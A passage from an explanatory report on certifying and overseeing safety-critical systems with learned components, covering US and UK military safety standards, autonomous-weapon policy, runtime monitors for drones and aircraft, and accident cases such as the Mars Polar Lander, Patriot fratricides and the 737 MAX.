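| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below about one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

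Pentagon acquisition rules set who may accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and High risks go to the service's head of acquisition. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the weapon's users, equal in rank to the official accepting the risk, must formally agree. These steps must be completed before anyone is exposed to the hazard, even in a test, and repeated if later mishaps show that the risk is greater than the engineers thought.

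Over a 20-year life, the gun has nearly one chance in ten of hitting a helicopter. An engineer could call that "unlikely, but possible", which makes the risk Serious, or "likely to occur sometime", which makes it High, so that a more senior official must decide whether to accept it. The standard limits this freedom by requiring programmes to document any numbers they assign to these phrases, and an appendix gives examples.

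An airliner that misses the FAA's probability limits can't be certified, but under the military risk matrix an official with the required authority can accept any risk, even one rated High. This makes the official's judgement, and the evidence behind it, much more important than in civil certification.

### Software that can fire the gun

Nobody has historical data on how often a new program will fail, so MIL-STD-882E uses a different method for software. Engineers first choose a *software control category*, which describes how much control the program has over something dangerous and what could stop it. They combine this with the severity to get a *criticality index* from 1 to 5:

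| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can detect a fault and safely intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent mechanism has time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, and every hazard has redundant, independent protection | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
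| 4. Influential: the program only informs decisions, and no mishap follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, and at index 3 it need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing further.

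The gun's program finds a target, aims and fires by itself. If nothing can intervene when it mistakes a helicopter for a drone, the program is in category 1 and the consequences are catastrophic, so its index is 1.

The company now adds a cut-out. A separate unit measures where the barrel is pointing, receives position reports from friendly aircraft, and breaks the firing circuit if the barrel comes within 5 degrees of one. The barrel turns at 60 degrees per second, so it crosses that margin in a twelfth of a second. An operator with a stop button couldn't react in that time, but a fast electronic cut-out could. The cut-out moves the software into category 2, but the index is still 1, so the programme has to do the same software work as before.

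The company could leave out the code analysis only if it reached index 2, which would mean satisfying category 3. To do so, it might require an operator to hold down a trigger before the gun can fire, and add a second cut-out with its own radar in case an aircraft's position reports fail. It would also need redundant protection against every other hazardous condition, such as firing while a maintenance crew is in front of the barrel.

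The first cut-out is still worth having because it makes the accident less likely, which can lower the risk level in the first table. However, it doesn't reduce the work on the software when a failure could kill. If the worst outcome were only critical, the same cut-out would lower the index from 1 to 2.

A programme can also decline to do the work. At index 1, the manager must then record the software's contribution as a High risk and either pay for the missing analysis or prepare a case for accepting that risk. If the programme completes the tasks, engineers use the results to reassess the hazard, according to an NDIA-hosted briefing.

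The standard defines software as instructions and data together, so a neural network's weights count as software. But the standard's list of tasks suits hand-written programs much better, because inspecting a network's code reveals almost nothing about what the network has learned. Most of the evidence that the gun can distinguish a helicopter from a drone would therefore have to come from the safety tests.

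### Updating the standard

MIL-STD-882E has not been replaced, and EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* still listed it as active in 2026. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current version to September 2023 and says that engineers must assess the hazards of autonomy and AI as part of system safety. The requirement does not specify how to do this for a trained model.

By 2024, a working group had already found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to slides hosted by NDIA. If the group recommended a revision and its parent council agreed, the Air Force would prepare an edition F and then decide what to put in an edition G. In the meantime, engineers borrow from other sources. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that the military standard gives little detail on which safety measures suit which level of risk, and proposes using the car industry's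 standard to fill the gap. Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programmes guidance on the software tasks. For machine learning, the Pentagon's most direct guidance is DoDM 5000.101, a December 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### Fit to fly

Military aircraft, crewed or not, also need an airworthiness approval. The American starting point is MIL-HDBK-516C, a 2014 handbook of criteria for areas including structures, engines, flight controls and software. For each criterion, it describes the standard to meet and a way to show compliance. The handbook isn't binding by itself. The programme and the service's airworthiness authority select and adapt the criteria that apply to the aircraft, and the agreed list becomes the basis for approval.

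If an aircraft does not meet a criterion, engineers assess the hazard with the MIL-STD-882E matrix, and the appropriate official decides whether to accept the risk. A fighter with a smaller bird-strike margin than the criteria call for might still fly, with a signed record of the risk.

The software criteria require identifying the functions that keep the aircraft safe, then every program and processor that supports them. A learned component in one of these functions would raise the same difficulties as in a civil aircraft, so the simplest solution is to keep learned components out of those functions.

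### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An airworthy drone can still attack the wrong target. The main American policy on this risk is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only targets that an operator has selected, either individually or as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

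The directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. Commanders and operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area they intended, it must stop or request further input.

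Developers must verify the hardware and software and look for unexpected behaviour when the parts work together. They must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. For the gun, those tests could use drones with radar reflectors to make them resemble helicopters, as well as ordinary drones flying straight at the base. The services must monitor the weapon in use and retest it if the software or the surroundings change.

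Another of the Pentagon's tests requires a demonstration that a weapon can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, whereas Europe's draft civil standard for learned components in aircraft requires frozen weights. Quick reprogramming is sensible in a war, because an enemy may find a trick that fools the network. But retraining produces a new network, so evidence from the old version only partly applies. The directive calls for enough retesting to show that changes haven't degraded critical safety features.

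Tests should establish that the weapon is robust enough to minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission. Without the mission condition, a weapon that never fired would meet the definition. Scharre (2023) notes that testing should "ensure" proper functioning in the previous edition but "provide sufficient confidence" in the current one, which he calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no set of tests can ensure that a neural network will function properly in every battle.

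Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They check the plans or results for testing, operator control and legal compliance.

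The airbase gun would probably avoid this review, because weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. The gun would lose the exemption if the company added a mode for shooting at people who climb the fence. Exempt weapons still need the same kinds of testing, but fewer senior people examine the results.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. It is hard to judge how much the review has restrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that it was still unclear whether any had.

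### Pressure to move faster

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there was no public sign of a new text by early December.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human starts each action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That reply describes current practice, which Directive 3000.09 would allow to change.

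On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that makes the argument for the airbase gun official policy. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Lawyers should finish their review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the full paperwork continues. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected version of the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

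Reusing reviews could save months without reducing safety, as long as the use is the same. A gun that passed its tests at a desert base might encounter gulls, fishing boats and civilian helicopters at a coastal one. Someone has to notice that this is a material change, and the memo encourages them to decide quickly.

The commander at the coastal base is responsible for that decision too. Directive 3000.09 directs commanders to use autonomous weapons in keeping with the weapons' testing and operator training, and the White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how their units use AI. A commander can't inspect a network's weights, so to use the gun responsibly, they need to be told, in language plain enough to act on, that the test images came from a desert. In AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), Admiral Frank Bradley, the head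 of US Special Operations Command, said he can imagine AI choosing targets, but people must first be confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend.

### The British safety case

British practice relies more on the contractor's argument that a system is safe. Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The contractor and the ministry must also reduce risks until the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

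For the gun, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for defending one named airbase. Supporting claims would be that the network recognises helicopters, that the cut-out works when the network fails, and that the crew can stop the gun. Each claim needs its own evidence. Moving the gun to the coast would undermine the top claim because the evidence would no longer match the location.

Def Stan 00-055 covers the software and programmable electronics. In the 1990s it required formal methods for safety-critical software, but it now lets a contractor propose a recognised standard, such as DO-178C, and argue that it is good enough for the hazard. *JSP 936*, the ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, adds rules for learned components. It turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and human responsibility, into duties that apply throughout a system's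 life, and makes named senior officers responsible for making sure their organisations follow them.

A safety case suits a neural network better than a fixed list of tasks does, because the contractor can use whatever evidence is relevant. But a well-written safety case can still be wrong. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazard that destroyed it.

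NATO's standards cover parts of the problem. AOP-52 gives guidance on software safety for munitions, and MIL-STD-882E refers users to it. STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for larger fixed-wing drones, but its first edition excluded weapon release and flight that the crew can't predict. These are two of the main difficulties with an armed autonomous aircraft.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

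The US Air Force is building such aircraft. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the FQ-42A and Anduril makes the FQ-44A, and the prototypes are called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A. The Air Force wants at least 500 CCA in service by 2032. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reports that in June the Air Force awarded contracts for producing the aircraft and for the *mission autonomy*, the software that decides how to carry out a task.

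The contracts follow a division in the design. Flight-critical software keeps the jet stable, controls the engine and stays within structural limits. Mission autonomy software controls where the jet goes and what it does, through an interface that the government defined and owns. The Air Force can therefore replace one company's mission software with another's without reopening the whole airworthiness case, much as engineers changed the learned agents on the X-62A. It has kept several suppliers in competition, but sources differ on how many. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, counts six companies, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* reports that three firms were still competing besides the two aircraft makers. In late September the general in charge said a choice was close, according to Shephard Media's *US Air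 Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*.

Separating the mission software from the flight software protects the jet from some bad commands but not all. If the mission software commands a turn that would break the wing, the flight software can reject the command. Suppose instead that the jet should fly 300 metres to the right of an F-22, and the mission software wrongly sets the distance to zero. The speed, bank angle and engine settings would all be normal, so the flight software would steer the jet into the F-22. Preventing this requires another check that uses the F-22's position.

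The flights so far have moved gradually towards combat tasks:

- **February 2026:** a YFQ-44A began carrying an inert AIM-120 missile without releasing it.
- **July:** a YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120 at a digital target. Onboard software received the target data, and a human operator authorised the shot.
- **October:** an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad instructions, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks.
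- **By early December:** a YFQ-42 had launched an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay.

The first two entries come from *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026), published by Primary Ignition, an investment site that draws on the defence press. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports the October flight, and Singsit's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (2026) reports the internal launch.

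According to Primary Ignition, the Air Force has confirmed that only a human operator can authorise weapon release. If operators also select every target, the aircraft is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. But under Directive 3000.09, a weapon system with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous. A software update that let the aircraft choose its own targets when its radio link failed would therefore require the review, even if the crew never expected to use that mode.

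Officials have said much less in public about the safety evidence for the mission software. In statements on the October flight, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink praised its "unprecedented speed" and General Ken Wilsbach, the chief of staff, said the service must test often and learn fast. The flights show that the sequence from order to missile launch can work, but not how often the software misreads an order.

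MIL-STD-882E is also rather coarse for these aircraft. Primary Ignition cites an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150, or $30 million each. Losing one in an empty desert would therefore count as catastrophic on cost alone, the same severity as killing a person. An official who sees only the risk level can't tell which of the two is at stake.

### Who does the testing

These approvals all rely on test results, and the Pentagon has cut the office that independently checks them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major weapons and judges whether the testing was realistic enough. In May 2025 Hegseth reduced the office's staff from 94 to 46. The cut did not remove the test ranges or crews, because the services run most tests themselves. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million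 a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes properly.

The Pentagon is reorganising how it develops autonomous weapons. Hegseth launched Project Agincourt in September 2026 to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders issued deadlines two months later. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one organisation would develop the technology and run developmental tests, while a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests.

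Putting testers and users together helps because operators know how an enemy behaves and can report a fault to the developers the same day. But a commander who urgently needs the airbase gun would then oversee the people deciding whether it works. An outside office has less reason to be lenient, but it needs enough staff to examine the results.

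## Does a backstop let the learned part meet a lower standard?

No company has an accepted way to develop a neural network to level A, because the draft civil standard for learned components stops at level C. Engineers who favour containment argue that a lower level should be enough if a small level A monitor prevents every catastrophic outcome, since the network's failures could then waste time and money but not kill anyone. Engineers who favour component assurance reply that a monitor is an extra layer of protection and doesn't justify a weak network. Learned components could take part in functions whose failure would be catastrophic if they were given credit for the monitor, but the level C limit otherwise keeps them out.

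### How two items share the burden

ARP4754B already lets conventional software earn a lower level in this way. Engineers list every combination of errors and failures that could cause a given hazard. *Functional failure set* is the name for each combination, and *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of slides from an FAA conference, defines it as the member or group of members whose misbehaviour leads to the hazard. A member that can cause the hazard alone needs the full level. If several independent members must all go wrong, the engineers may divide the burden. For a catastrophic hazard, the 2010 edition of the standard gave them two options:

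- Keep one member at level A. Each other member gets the level that matches the worst its own errors could do, but never lower than C.
- Put two members at level B. Any others follow the same rule, again with a floor of C.

*ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*, a page by the training company AFuzion, lists changes to level assignment among the updates in ARP4754B, the current edition. EASA's guidance on machine learning cites that edition and still treats a reduced level as a possible outcome of the process.

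Suppose a learned planner chooses the route of a large cargo drone, and leaving the permitted area would put the drone over a town. On its own, the planner needs level A. The company then adds a geofence unit that has its own satellite receiver and can take over and land the drone at a prepared site. The drone now leaves the permitted area only if the planner chooses a bad route and the unit fails to stop it. The unit gets level A. If the planner chooses a bad route while the unit works, the drone lands early and someone has to fetch it. That would justify level D for the planner, but the floor raises it to C.

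That brings the planner within the draft standard's limit. The option with two members at level B doesn't help, because B is above the limit too.

### What the company has to prove

The company has to show two kinds of independence. *Functional independence* means that one mistake in the requirements can't make both members fail. If the planner and the geofence unit load their boundaries from the same map file, a single wrong coordinate sends the drone over the town and the unit doesn't stop it. *Development independence* means that one mistake in building the two members can't make both fail. If both programs use the same library to convert latitude and longitude into metres, an error in the library alone could cause the hazard, so the library needs level A even though the planner doesn't.

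Coverage is easier to overlook. The planner can cause several hazards, and the geofence unit guards against only one of them:

| What the planner could cause | What stops it | Level the planner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drone leaves its area | Level A geofence unit | C |
| Drone runs out of power over houses | Level A battery monitor that forces an early landing | C |
| Drone hits a light aircraft inside its area | Nothing | A |
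| Drone arrives late | Nothing | E |

The planner has to meet level A, the strictest level in the last column. The geofence unit and the battery monitor make the drone safer, but the planner's required level won't drop until the company also adds a monitor for other aircraft. That monitor might then command a turn across the boundary that the geofence unit enforces.

The fallback has to be safe as well. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations by NASA researchers meant to inform the FAA, recommends that developers verify that the fallback works from any state in which the monitor might trigger it. Whatever disables the complex function must not also disable the monitor or the fallback, and multiple monitors on one aircraft must not contradict each other.

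Even if the company proves all of this, the planner can't be arbitrarily bad. Safety engineers don't normally give software a failure rate, but EASA wants developers of learned components to choose performance measures from which they can estimate the probability of each relevant failure. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor independently misses one such command in 100,000:

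1/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 100 million per flight hour

That is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To meet the limit with the same monitor, the planner has to cut its dangerous commands to one every 10,000 hours.

### What the authorities have refused

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither EASA nor the FAA gives a learned component any relief just because it is part of a larger system. This does not rule out the containment argument, because a component can be part of a larger system without having an independent monitor.

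The American evidence comes from the Collins cruise adviser, where the FAA gave the network no relief for being a sub-component of the software. But the function was already at level D, so the dispute over a level A monitor never arose. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret the FAA's position as requiring AI to meet the same safety benchmarks as an equivalent conventional system. If they are right, that position arguably helps the advocates of containment, because a conventional planner behind the same geofence unit could be developed to level C.

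EASA's wording is narrower than the industry summary of it. Applicants are to use ARP4754B to set levels down to the machine learning constituent, but EASA doesn't allow any reduction for items within a constituent. Suppose a runway detector is a level C constituent containing a network and code that discards impossible corner positions. The company can't argue that the network needs only level D because the code catches its mistakes.

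That passage doesn't expressly rule out credit for a monitor outside the constituent, and ARP4754B, which EASA tells applicants to use, takes independent members into account. Allowing the credit seems the better reading, because the same passage lets different constituents in one system have different levels. A strict reader could still object that the network is an item within a constituent, so its level can't fall for any reason. A company would be unwise to design an aircraft around the permissive reading without asking EASA first, because the agency's stated reason for caution, limited experience, also applies to a monitored network.

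EASA accepts that developers may be unable to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability, and allows *safety risk mitigation* to deal with the remaining risk. Examples include a monitor that checks the network's output, switches the learned system off and hands over to a conventional backup. Mitigation can compensate for a gap in the evidence at a given level, such as an incomplete explanation of how the network recognises a runway, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. The level is an input to this process, so a company can't use mitigation to excuse choosing the wrong level.

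EASA goes further for tools used on the ground. In its 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, it says that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. This is the same containment argument, but an engineer who rejects a tool's answer has time to work out another, while a monitor in flight has to find the error in time and have somewhere safe to send the aircraft.

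### NASA's objection

The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, the industry standard for runtime assurance, supports putting a monitor around functions that have not been through traditional development assurance. Brat and Pai instead recommend that the monitored function keep its assurance obligations, because good development is a second defence against hazards that emerge when the parts interact.

They also cite the standard's own warning against using a monitor to make up for a poor complex function. The usual way to find out whether a function is poor is to check it against assurance objectives, so they argue that those objectives have to remain.

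This is a good argument against having no standard for the network, but a much weaker one against level C, which still includes many objectives. Brat and Pai require the monitor's assurance to be at least as high as the network's, but they don't say that the network must meet the level it would have needed without the monitor. The cargo drone's combination of level A for the monitor and level C for the network therefore seems compatible with their recommendations.

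*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes verification methods for deep networks as being in their infancy and often providing only fairly weak guarantees. If more work on the network would add little confidence, that effort might be better put into the monitor.

Aviation authorities have studied the idea, but research of this kind is a long way from an approval. The FAA's *Initial Investigations Into Alternate Certification Approaches Using Run-Time Assurance* (2019) concerned autopilots for small aircraft. NASA and the FAA also sought research on alternatives to development assurance, and *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) applied a monitor to the combined flight and engine controls of a notional electric vertical-takeoff aircraft. *Architecting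 Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) found relatively little guidance in the aviation literature on how the choice of architecture should affect the allocation of safety requirements, even for traditional systems.

### A geofence

The geofence is the best case for containment. The monitor needs only position, speed and a map, all of which it can get independently of the planner. Its rule also matches the hazard, which is the drone leaving the boundary. For that one hazard, level C for the planner looks justified.

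The remaining risk comes from taking over when nothing is wrong. Suppose a delivery company makes 1,000 flights a day, or 365,000 a year. Without a monitor, one flight in 100,000 would escape, and each escape would have a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. The monitor prevents those deaths, but it also cuts the power needlessly on one flight in 500, and each resulting fall has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone.

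| | Events a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes prevented | 3.65 | 0.037 saved |
| Needless power cuts | 730 | 0.073 caused |

This monitor would cause twice as many deaths as it prevented, even if it never missed an escape. The two would be equal at one needless takeover in 1,000 flights. If the monitor could instead land the drone at a prepared site, with a one-in-a-million chance of a death each time, the same 730 takeovers would cause about 0.0007 deaths a year. The company would still lose one delivery in 500, which may be tolerable for parcels but less tolerable for blood.

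Brat and Pai suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false alarms. That holds when the monitor's response is to divert to a prepared landing site, but not when it is to cut power. They also recommend weighing the harm from a failed response against the benefit of a successful one, which is the better guide here. A needless power cut can kill people even if the planner has made no error, so the geofence unit would need level A for that reason alone.

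### Finding a runway

A monitor for runway detection needs the runway's position, and a second camera network can't provide it at level A because that network would also be a learned component.

A monitor that uses conventional sensors can catch some of the network's errors. Suppose it compares the network's output with satellite navigation and a runway database, and the monitor's own position may be wrong by 10 metres. It would easily detect an aircraft lined up with a taxiway 100 metres to the side. But on a runway 18 metres wide, an error of 8 metres can put a wheel in the grass, and the monitor can't reliably detect that without also rejecting good approaches. The company could claim credit for the monitor against landing on the wrong surface, but not against running off the edge.

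Jamming makes this worse, because the monitor stops working when satellite navigation fails, which is when the camera is most useful. The aircraft could abandon the approach whenever it loses the satellite signal, but then the camera would add much less.

The fallback in the air is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. This is usually safe, but it uses fuel. If the monitor wrongly rejects one approach in 50, and each error is independent, two rejections in a row would happen about once in 2,500 landings. They would be more common in practice, because a cause such as low sun is likely to still be there ten minutes later. A wrong rejection is therefore a safety risk for an aircraft with fuel for only two attempts.

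The fallback is easier on the ground. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) examines a neural network that uses camera images to guide an uncrewed aircraft along the middle of a runway. If a monitor detects that such a system may be unreliable at taxiing speed, the aircraft can brake and wait, provided no other aircraft is about to land behind it.

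Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) propose a measure called *assurance efficacy*, which accounts for the cost, time and uncertainty of verifying each possible mitigation. A geofence should score well on it. A runway monitor with its own perception might take nearly as much work to verify as the network it monitors, and the company could do better by restricting the network to runways where a simple check is enough.

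### Choosing a target

For a weapon, the obvious fallback is not to fire. A loitering munition searching for a parked vehicle can often do this, since it can circle and look again, or give up. A simple monitor could hold it to a permitted area and time window, and should get credit for preventing attacks outside those limits. Inside the area, the network still has to identify the target, so its required assurance level shouldn't be lowered.

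The automatic gun at the airbase has no such easy fallback. On the earlier figures, it prevents three expected deaths a year and causes 0.03 by hitting a friendly helicopter. Suppose the company adds a second identification check that must agree before the gun fires. At best, the check removes all of the 0.03. If it wrongly blocks 5% of the shots at real attackers, and the deaths prevented fall in proportion, it costs:

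3 × 0.05 = 0.15 deaths a year

On these figures, the check would be worth having only if it blocked fewer than 1% of good shots. Wrongly blocking a shot is also a hazard, and the check can do this even when the network is right. A third check would further protect the helicopter but increase the risk to people on the base. The cut-out based on friendly position reports avoids most of this trade-off because it allows most shots, but it doesn't protect a civilian helicopter that isn't sending reports.

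## Do rules and backstops hold when needed? What accidents show

Giving a system credit for its monitor assumes that engineers can write the right rules and that the monitor won't fail at the same moment as the system it guards. Accident investigators test both assumptions when they work out what the rules were and why the safeguards didn't help. Their reports cover only cases where something went wrong and leave out, for example, the pilots whom Auto GCAS saved. The reports are therefore much better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they do. None of the machines in the older cases below had a learned component.

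### A false touchdown on Mars

NASA's Mars Polar Lander began its descent on 3 December 1999 and made no further contact. It sent no data on the way down, so the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives only a probable cause, although the laboratory's review board had little doubt about it. The lander's software probably shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

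Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. In simplified form, the software did this for each leg:

```
every 10 milliseconds:
    if sensor is on now and was on last time:   landed = true
    if landed and height has reached 40 m:      stop engines
```

The board's explanation has four steps:

1. The legs unfolded while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt switched a sensor on for a few hundredths of a second.
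2. The software read the sensor twice in that time and set "landed" to true.
3. The leg settled and the sensor switched off, but "landed" stayed true.
4. About a minute later, the radar detected a height of 40 metres. The software checked for sensors that were stuck on, found none, and stopped the engines.

One extra line of code that reset "landed" to false at the start of each cycle would have prevented this. The lander's engineers had written a suitable rule. According to the board's technical findings in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the system requirements barred the software from using touchdown data above a set height, but the software specification omitted this requirement, so nobody tested for it.

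A proof could have missed the fault too, depending on how someone translated the rule. Compare these formulas:

□ ( stopEngines → at40mOrBelow )

□ ( stopEngines → sensorOn )

The faulty software satisfies the first formula because it waits until 40 metres to stop the engines. It violates the second, but a model checker would find this only if the model allowed a sensor to flicker as the legs unfolded.

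The engineers had several chances to learn about the flicker. A test of the leg in June 1997 recorded it, but nobody recognised its importance, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend the code review two weeks later. In June 1998 a test of the whole spacecraft ran the touchdown software while the legs unfolded, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians fixed the wiring but did not repeat the leg test. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which conducted a separate review of NASA's Mars missions, also pointed to the missing requirement and the miswired test.

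### Two aircraft and the Patriot

A US Army Patriot air defence missile system followed its rules as written when it shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado near the aircraft's base in Kuwait in March 2003, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found the classification criteria much too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it started its descent. One criterion was the lack of a reply to an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, an automatic radio challenge, so a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF equipment could meet it as well as an enemy missile. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the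 crew didn't know about.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and this crew followed its rules of engagement. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out how rare real targets were. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The system also shot down two friendly aircraft, which gives two very different error rates:

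2 ÷ 41,000 sorties ≈ 1 in 20,500

2 ÷ 11 engagements ≈ 18%

The first figure would look good in a test report, but the U.S. Army Research Laboratory used the second and called it unacceptable. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a classifier can identify nearly every aircraft correctly even though a large share of those it marks for the crew to shoot are friendly. This applies equally to a neural network.

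The second aircraft was a US Navy F-18, and the Patriot shot it down despite a new safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that after the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept the launchers on standby, so none could fire until switched to ready, but the system stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a shot, but the first available launcher fired automatically.

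Like an interlock, the standby setting kept the weapon from firing until a person took it out of standby. Its weakness was that this one action both prepared the weapon and allowed it to fire. A crewed combat aircraft separates these two steps with a master arm switch and a release button.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. This would help only if they also had better information than the system's own label for a target and enough time to use it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for over 35 years, thinks the Army trusted the automation naively and failed to prepare crews to supervise it.

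### One sensor on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

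In Boeing's early design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but safety documents it had given the FAA still described the weaker version. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. FAA rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophic outcome, but not a major one, so this classification let MCAS depend on one sensor.

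Developing MCAS to a stricter assurance level would have helped little by itself, because the software did what its requirements specified. A correct hazard classification would have forced Boeing to change those requirements. The redesigned version compares both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### The Ariane 5's identical backup

A backup unit doesn't protect against a fault it shares with the main unit. Europe's first Ariane 5 rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup that could take over immediately, but they had identical hardware and software. On 4 June 1996, both shut down about 37 seconds into the flight.

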